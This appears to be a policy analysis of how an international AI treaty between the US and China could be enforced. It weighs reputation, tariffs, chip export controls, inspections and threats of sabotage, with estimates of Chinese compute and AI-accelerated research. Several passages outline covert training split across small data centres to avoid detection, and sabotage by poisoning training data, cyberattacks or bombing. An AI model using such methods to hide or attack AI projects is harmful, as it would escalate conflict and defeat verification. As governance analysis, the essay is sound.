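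Shutting out a violator is also self-defeating when an agreement needs everyone. Brewster notes that the parties to a climate treaty would not bar a country that missed its targets from the next one, because its emissions would do more harm if it were outside the treaty. A limit on AI would be useless without China or the United States. Guzman's argument therefore requires the violator to lose other deals, such as trade agreements, which again raises the problem that a state can have separate reputations in different areas.

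*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that a state that breaks a security commitment loses more than future treaties, because it shows a threatening lack of restraint. Its neighbours might build up their forces or form closer alliances, which would hurt even a state that wanted no more agreements.

Brewster also objects that Guzman's theory fits almost any outcome. In 2002, for example, the United States raised steel tariffs in violation of World Trade Organization rules. The theory could support the view that this damaged American credibility on every subject, or the view that it did so only on a few politically sensitive goods.

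### Evidence from debt, military disputes and voters

Government debt is a good place to measure reputation, because foreign lenders usually have trouble seizing a government's assets and set interest rates by how likely they think it is to repay. *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt* (Tomz 2007) introduces a study of three centuries of lending. It divides governments into those that repay even in hard times, those that repay only in good times, and those that often fail to repay even then. Lenders cannot tell these types apart at first, so they should charge a new borrower more than one with a long record of repayment, and think worse of a government that defaults in a boom than of one that defaults in a depression.

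Tomz found that lending and repayment consistently followed reputation, and found surprisingly little evidence that creditors forced governments to pay through military threats, trade sanctions or collusion to deny them new loans. But Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier's *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (2010) found that from 1870 to 1913, creditor countries often sent gunboats or took control of a defaulter's finances, and that these measures worked.

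The size of the breach matters too. In *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts* (2013), Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch examined 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Governments that imposed larger losses on their creditors paid higher interest afterwards and waited longer before they could borrow again.

However, debt meets all of Guzman's conditions, while a secret training run would probably meet none of them. A loan contract states an amount and a date, everyone can see a missed payment, and most governments need to borrow again.

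Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) deals more directly with security, although it examines states' reputation for being willing to fight rather than for keeping promises. It uses records of 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. After accounting for how often each state got into disputes, it found that a state that had backed down without using force was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge the next year as a state that had not backed down in the previous decade. Challenges from states that had no part in the original dispute also rose, but only by about 60 percent.

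The results partly support both sides of the argument over separate reputations. A state that gave way over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Giving way over something else had a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. But replacing the leader who gave way made no clear difference, so a new government may not get the fresh start that Brewster describes. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* notes that scholars increasingly think reputations attach to both states and leaders.

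A reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks agreed that America's record probably influences how allies and adversaries judge its threats and promises, but argued that states do not behave as they would if reputation worked in a simple way. The pattern in the disputes could also have another cause, since a state that gives way may be weak in ways the data do not capture. If reputation does explain the pattern, a government that tries to keep the peace by ignoring one violation of an AI agreement may invite another.

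Leaders can also lose support at home for breaking their word, a loss political scientists call audience costs. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz gave Americans a story in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the empty threat.

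Voters seem less attached to treaties. Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) asked Americans about trade restrictions that would break an international agreement. The breach bothered people with no firm opinion on trade, but those with firm opinions mostly judged the policy itself. Geoffrey Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013) found that mentioning treaty commitments reduced support for torture only modestly.

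Governments can also defend themselves. *Strategies of Contestation* describes how American officials responded in various ways to accusations of torture. A government accused of breaking an AI limit could deny it, call it an accident or say that the other side cheated first. Many voters might approve of a breach they thought had put their country ahead. China's leaders face no competitive elections and control most of the news, so they would probably face even less backlash at home.

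### The Seoul commitments

AI companies have already made promises that outsiders can check. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

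METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies in its March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By that count, eight of the 20 had missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date too and published one in August 2025. In July, after the second missed date, the US Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, so the delays evidently did not count much against the company there.

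Other accusations were harder to judge. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report. Google had called the release experimental, published a short report some weeks later and said it was keeping its promises. Under the commitments, companies should be open about their safety measures but may withhold sensitive commercial information. There is no deadline for a report on each model, so both sides had a reasonable argument.

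The Seoul record is mainly evidence about companies. A company that breaks a promise may lose employees, customers or investors, who can all go to a competitor. Governments that need a partner on AI cannot replace China or the United States so easily. They also would not normally blame Beijing for Zhipu's failure to publish a document. A treaty would make each state responsible for the companies on its territory. Even then, a country's companies could all have excellent records while its military secretly trained a forbidden model.

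Governments made a looser promise of their own in Seoul. The United States, 26 other countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks and have proposals ready for the Paris summit. That summit produced no thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign its final statement. No government seems to have lost much trust over the missing thresholds, partly because the promise was too loose for anyone to say who had broken it.

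### Scorecards, peer review and incident reports

A scorecard turns scattered facts into a comparison that outsiders can understand. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven AI companies in July 2025 and gave none higher than a C+. Governments sometimes respond to grades. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *Politics by Number* (2015) that countries were more likely to outlaw human trafficking once the United States included them in its annual trafficking report. The United States can also cut some aid to countries with the worst grade, so reputation may not explain the whole effect. An AI scorecard published by one rival would also have little credibility with the other.

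A peer review finding is harder to dismiss as propaganda than an accusation from Washington or Beijing, because officials from several countries examine each member by the same standard. The Financial Action Task Force conducts such reviews before it decides which countries to list. Reviewers can read laws and interview regulators, but they cannot find a data centre that the host government hides from them.

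Incident reports could provide information that no outsider has, but states have a reason to hide accidents if reporting them makes other countries trust them less. Aviation regulators deal with this problem by protecting pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. An AI agreement could similarly treat a prompt report as a sign of good faith, so that a state loses trust only for incidents it hid. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2026 could eventually serve this purpose.

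### Secret breaches and vague rules

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows that reputation may do little against a major power that hides a breach. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but it then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

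The convention had no inspections, and it allowed work with dangerous germs for "protective or other peaceful purposes", so a suspect laboratory could claim to be making vaccines. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. They complained in private, and in July 1991 the United States still signed START, a treaty with the Soviet Union to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. This is roughly what Downs and Jones would predict, since START had its own inspections and both sides badly wanted it.

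AI makes concealment easier in some ways, because a laboratory can use a forbidden model without releasing it or revealing what produced the results. Even if an intelligence agency found out, it might keep the evidence secret to protect its sources, as the United States did with some of its evidence on Russia's 9M729 missile. Third countries would then have to choose between an accusation and a denial, and many would believe whichever side they already trusted.

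Vague rules would also protect a violator, since other states would learn little about its reliability from an apparent breach of a promise not to build "dangerous" AI. Even under a training cap of 10^24 operations, a state could argue over whether several connected training runs count as one. Negotiators who want reputation to matter should write limits as numbers, define how to count them and name a body that announces when a state has exceeded them. These measures would help most with breaches that someone can discover. A state that expected a secret model to give it a lasting lead might also expect to need fewer agreements afterwards, so it would have less reason to care if others eventually found out.

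## The case that these tools act too slowly and need force behind them

Tariffs, a chip cut-off or a loss of trust may not deter a state from building a forbidden AI model if it expects the model to give it a lasting lead before those penalties hurt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

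### How a few months could become a decisive lead

The argument depends on AI systems that do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer that builds one system able to do world-class research at about 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A state that cheated undetected for six months would then have made five years of progress at the old rate.

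That lead might let a state disable a rival's power grid and other infrastructure with a cyberweapon. In the worst case, the state could find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or stop its missiles in flight, so that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer protected it. The idea was already prominent in 2024, when the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage" and that every month of lead would matter.

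A violator that expects such an advantage can discount any penalty that would come after gaining it. In the rough calculation above, a 10 percent tariff from every other country cost China about 2 percent of its GDP a year. A Chinese government that expected to dominate its rivals within 18 months would expect to lose about 3 percent of one year's GDP, because it could then make them lift the tariff. In the repeated game, it would expect no later rounds in which anyone could punish it.

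The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a better model leads to a stronger military. Tracking submarines requires sensors across whole oceans, and missile defence requires a great many interceptors. These take time to build however good the design is, and rivals would keep their nuclear weapons in the meantime. Cyberweapons don't need factories, so they are probably the fastest route to an advantage, though perhaps not a permanent one.

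### What a chip cut-off removes, and when

Chip controls act on AI development directly but slowly. Suppose a state has 100 units of compute and adds 100 more each year, half of them imported. If suppliers cut it off, it still adds 50 a year from its own factories. After six months it has 125 units instead of 150, and after a year it has 150 instead of 200. The effect depends heavily on the share of new compute the state imports.

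| Share of new chips imported | Compute after six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, no cut-off | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| 20 percent | 140 | 180 | 260 |
| 50 percent | 125 | 150 | 200 |
| 90 percent | 105 | 110 | 120 |

Even the state that imports 90 percent of its chips keeps the 100 units it started with until they wear out. In this example, yearly additions are constant. If they grew quickly, new chips would soon exceed the old stock, and a cut-off would constrain the state sooner.

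The cut-off would slow research by less than it reduced compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one may do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't use every extra chip equally well. That is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the compute gives twice the speed. By this rule, the cut-off would slow research in the state that imported half its chips by about 9 percent after six months and 13 percent after a year. Those losses would matter little to a government that expected AI to make its research ten times faster.

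Rented compute can be withdrawn faster. If the same state also rented 50 units abroad, it would have 150 in total, and its suppliers could take away a third of that in a day. Stopping its chip imports would take two years to cause a one-third shortfall. But a state planning a breach would presumably move the important work to its own chips first.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that the crucial period for AI improving itself would come in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers were still catching up. If so, China would still need foreign chips when cutting them off mattered most, but the cut-off would have only about two years to work.

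### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

The best public evidence on the speed of AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

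METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back. This is a problem for chip controls, because a violator might speed up without buying more chips, although the AI systems doing its research would still need chips to run on.

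Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger rise in the productivity of research labour inside the company. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so if only the algorithms account for the doubling, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of two to three. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

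Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could be less than a year away. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

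The doubling is much better supported than the extrapolation. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

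If AI progress doubles in speed, a violation hidden for six months yields a year of progress at the old rate. That is a serious problem for slow penalties, but a tenfold speed-up would be much worse, because the same violation would yield five years of progress.

The gap between American and Chinese models is already small. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In October 2026, Parrack put the American research lead at a few months. A secret Chinese programme could therefore catch up with paused American models before anyone responded. A secret American programme would start ahead and could be well over a year ahead by then.

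### How soon others would notice

Researchers have written more about whether inspectors could find a hidden AI project than about how long it would take, and they disagree about how hard the search would be. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think covert data centres may be hard to find and prefer to track chips from the factory onwards.

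Scher and Thiergart note that a state could split one large training run across several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each. At the ratio of chips to power that Koopmanschap and Barten use, each site would draw about 5 megawatts, half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. So Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right about the largest data centres, but a careful violator would use smaller sites instead.

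Hidden nuclear sites suggest that detection takes years when a state keeps inspectors out. Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar in about 2001, and Israel and the United States identified it only in 2007. Iran had been building its enrichment plant at Fordow for two or three years when Western leaders exposed it in September 2009, although their intelligence agencies had known about it for some time.

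An AI agreement with inspectors and a register of chips should do better. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites immediately, if governments let them in. Most of the more technical methods would need years of development, which would be a reason to start work on them before anyone signs an agreement.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

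Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable them, a strategy they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think this threat already exists without any treaty. Each state would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such deterrence may arise by default, and suggests that states might restrain themselves without any attack.

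A state would begin with espionage. Its hackers or agents inside the rival's project could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might never notice. If that didn't work, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one could take three to five times as long to build.

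Sabotage can work within days and, unlike a tariff, it stops the forbidden project itself.

The MIRI draft agreement reserves cyberattacks and hardware seizures as a last resort against a country that keeps breaking a written limit despite sanctions and visa bans. Scher and colleagues want enforcement against every country because a deal between the United States and China alone would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years. They expect the two powers and their partners to be able to suppress anyone else's project. This is plausible while both powers cooperate, but if one of them breaks the agreement, the other has to threaten a nuclear-armed rival.

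### Red lines, escalation and hidden chips

Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would see. A government threatening sabotage has to decide when a rival's research has become intolerable, and AI progress has no obvious point at which that happens. METR spent 11 weeks inside a cooperative company and still could not rule out a speedup of either 1.3 times or 3 times. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less to go on. If it put the threshold in the wrong place, its government could attack an ordinary commercial project or attack too late.

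Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They want rivals to agree on a ladder of responses and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. But settling those details would require much of the negotiation that they say deterrence can avoid. The MIRI draft's numerical cap sets a clearer line, but two rivals would first have to sign it.

An attack could also lead to war between nuclear powers. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war, and a cyberattack on a power plant could cut off electricity to hospitals. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against it, even though China was far weaker then than it is now, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

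Covert sabotage carries less risk of war but deters less, because a developer may blame a failed training run on bad luck. Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before.

Most importantly, force doesn't shorten the detection lag. A government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. The threat of attack may lengthen the lag by giving a state a reason to scatter its chips among small sites and keep inspectors away. Once training has finished, the state can copy the model to other data centres, so bombing the original one would achieve much less.

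### How economic tools could still be fast enough

Supporters of economic tools can reply that the violator's speed matters only in comparison with everyone else's. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its lead in compute, about nine to one, amounts to several years, while its lead in research amounts to only a few months. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much as China left for other uses (8.5 units against 0.5).

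Other estimates of the lead are broadly similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77 percent of compute capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one and growing.

The same lead would help the United States respond to a breach. Suppose both countries have stopped developing AI at the same level, and China secretly resumes with all its compute for six months before the United States finds out. By the square-root rule, nine times the compute would let the United States do research three times as fast as China. It would close the gap by two months every month and catch up after three. At 1.9 times China's speed, Parrack's figure for a single leading lab, catching up would take nearly seven months.

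The calculation fails if the forbidden models speed up China's own research. If they made it three times as fast, the two countries would advance at the same rate and the United States would never close the gap. With any greater speedup, the United States would fall further behind. A nine-to-one lead in compute can therefore offset a moderate speedup in the violator's research, but not a tenfold one.

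It also protects only the United States. If the Americans secretly resumed, China would have a ninth of the compute and would fall further behind every month, even after it found out. China therefore has more reason to want a penalty that doesn't depend on catching up, such as the veto over chipmaking tools in the MIRI draft or the ability to sabotage American data centres.

A violator that wants to stay hidden also has to use much less than all its compute. The AI Futures Project thought China could hide at most about 1.5 percent of its compute under the project's proposed plan. By the square-root rule, a programme that small would do research at about 12 percent of full speed, so even a tenfold acceleration would leave it only slightly faster than normal. The rule may not hold at such extremes, and the 1.5 percent estimate assumes that inspectors have counted nearly all the chips. Even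 so, a cheating government has to choose between a large programme, which others should notice fairly soon, and a small one that takes longer.

Stolen models could help a small programme catch up quickly. Parrack warns that the American lead is largely illusory if China can steal models or copy the methods behind them, and wants to use a slowdown to improve security. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that if American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate or steal.

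Governments can also save time by agreeing on the penalty before anyone breaks the limit. A 2015 UN resolution on the nuclear deal with Iran let any party to the deal report a serious breach. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

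An AI agreement could be enforced even faster if it required cloud companies to suspend a country's accounts as soon as inspectors reported a breach or lost access to a site. But a false alarm would also trigger an immediate suspension.

Setting the limit well below the danger point gives the parties more time to find a violation. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous, so they deliberately set a cautious cap of 10^24 operations. Developers had already exceeded it by 2025 with models such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24. Their draft agreement would also require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22.

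Suppose the real danger begins at 10^27 operations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100 chips would pass the cap in just over two days but would need more than six years to reach the danger point. If better methods cut the compute required by two thirds each year, then after three years the same cluster would need only about 12 weeks. So a low cap gives inspectors years to find a violation at first, but only months once methods have improved.

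A limit on research itself could address the acceleration more directly. Amodei proposes that American legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to move compute from improving their models to other uses, with independent auditors checking the figures. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough, and would use the year to put a stronger agreement in place.

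### Which tools work at which speed

To compare the tools, suppose that a decisive lead takes three years of progress at the old rate, an invented figure. At double that rate, a violator needs 18 months, and if inspectors find the breach after six months, the other parties have a year to respond. At ten times the old rate, the violator needs less than four months, and finding the breach after one month leaves the other parties about two and a half months.

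| Tool | Double speed, with a year left | Ten times the speed, with two and a half months left |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Useful to a state with much more compute than the violator | Probably too slow, because the violator's research has sped up too |
| Trade and market access | Some use if the parties agreed the penalty in advance | Almost none |
| New chips and chipmaking tools | About a quarter less compute for a state that imports half its chips | About 9 percent less compute for the same state |
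| Rented compute | Useful if the violator depends on it | Useful if the violator depends on it |
| Reputation | Useful if the violator still expects to need partners | Almost none |
| Sabotage | Useful if the project is in a known place, but risks war | Useful if the project is in a known place, but risks war |

The case for force is strongest when a violator could gain a decisive lead within months but others would find the project in time to stop it. If inspectors took six months to find a violator developing AI at ten times the old speed, the violator would already have its decisive lead, and even sabotage would come too late. The case is also weaker if no lead would be decisive, as may be true while rivals keep a secure nuclear deterrent. The violator would then face tariffs, a chip shortage and a loss of trust for years, so even slow penalties could deter it.

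## Can chip suppliers still deny China enough computing power?

Recent estimates put US computing power at six to ten times China's. That lead is probably enough to stop China from overtaking American companies in an open race, but China could still train a model above the caps researchers have proposed, because one large training run needs only a small part of the compute China already has.

### What the controls covered from 2022 to 2026

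In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell AI chips to China if they exceeded limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of connections between chips. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but had slower connections, and sold nearly 240,000 of them in China within a year.

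In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip export rules to cover both chips, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It also extended the licence requirement to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then sold China about 1.5 million H20s. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, so it is much better at running AI models than at training them.

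Allied governments mainly restricted chipmaking tools. The Netherlands had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for the better models of ASML's immersion machines, the next most advanced kind, and Japan began requiring them for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea.

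In January 2026 Washington stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200 and began deciding case by case, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of each chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that in May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed licences. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from someone else's data centre in Malaysia.

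The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted such rentals from 19 November. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Finally, it makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

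"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 760 H100s would pass their proposed cap of 10^24 operations in about 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore exceed that cap on rented chips without anyone needing a licence under the new rule.

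The rule also leaves a larger gap, because Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, but the Senate has not (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

### Where China gets its compute

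ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or rent, mostly using sales up to the end of 2025. It converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their arithmetic speed. The last column below applies the earlier distinction between chips a customer has and chips it rents.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | What a cut-off would remove at once |
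|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Nearly all |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | None |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | None |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | None |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | About 36 percent |

ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and it came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents as well. This match is only weak support for the figure, because the total depends heavily on an assumed utilization rate. The author calculated a need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then scaled it up on the assumption that only 20 percent of China's capacity is in use at any time. At 40 percent, the total would be 1.4 million.

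Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-designed total. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined speed of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equal to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4 percent of it. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American capacity. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

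High-bandwidth memory seems to limit Huawei's production of AI chips more than factory capacity does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of those in its baseline forecast. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's chips this year depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in. Another 750,000 use slower, ordinary memory, which leaves only 240,000 with high-bandwidth memory made in China.

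Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. That is a low estimate of Chinese production because it leaves out smuggled memory, chips with ordinary memory and every other Chinese designer. Chinese memory production is also growing fast. Under optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

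Lithography will probably hold China back for longer than memory. SMIC makes its finest patterns by exposing each wafer several times with older machines, which raises costs and slows production. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors in a given area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines will be ready before the end of the decade.

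**Licensed imports.** ChinaTalk counted no H200s because it could not confirm any orders. The licences could still matter if China began buying H200s in large numbers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese developers could use chips of the H200's generation to build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50 percent higher cost.

**Diverted chips.** The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after one criminal case became public. Nanos and colleagues think the number is much higher. They say restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, and they find at least $11 billion worth in public trade data for 2026 alone. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of chips to power, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.5 million H100s, more than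 three times ChinaTalk's central estimate. If that is right, China's total is closer to 4 million than 2.8 million.

**Rented capacity.** Before the November rule, rented compute was on course to grow fastest. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that it would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially.

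The rule already seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. It is too early to say how much of the capacity China will lose, because the deadline for existing services is more than two months away and the government may grant some licences.

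### How the gap could change by 2030

Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In its strict enforcement scenario, Washington blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratio peaks at 7:1 in 2027 under the transactional policy, while strict enforcement doubles it that year, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the ratio also depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

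| Policy | 2030, weak growth in Chinese production | 2030, strong growth in Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 to 1 (China has 20 percent of the US total) | 3 to 1 (33 percent) |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 (6 percent) | 5 to 1 (20 percent) |

Strict enforcement deprives China of roughly the same amount of compute whether its own production is weak or strong. If the American total is the same under both policies, the loss equals about 14 percent of that total when Chinese production is weak and 13 percent when it is strong. But this is about 70 percent of China's compute in the weak case and only 40 percent in the strong case, because China would have more compute of its own.

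Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. Its strong-growth case also looks more favorable to China than Epoch AI's optimistic case. However, Epoch AI counts only Huawei, while Rhodium Group includes other Chinese chipmakers.

Other estimates of today's gap differ partly because they count different chips. Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts it at seven to one. The treatment of rented chips could explain a difference of this size. ChinaTalk compares its figure of 2.8 million for China with a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The American advantage is six to one if the United States can use all the rest, and ten to one if the chips that China rents are also counted as American.

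The Institute for Progress estimated a much larger ratio, 31 to 1, because it counted the new compute each country would obtain in 2026 if the United States banned exports and nobody smuggled chips. A country's total compute changes more slowly than its yearly additions because it keeps its older chips. The estimated ratio falls below 4 to 1 if the United States allows sales of the B30A, a more advanced chip than the H200. One decision on export licences could therefore matter more than several years of growth in Chinese production.

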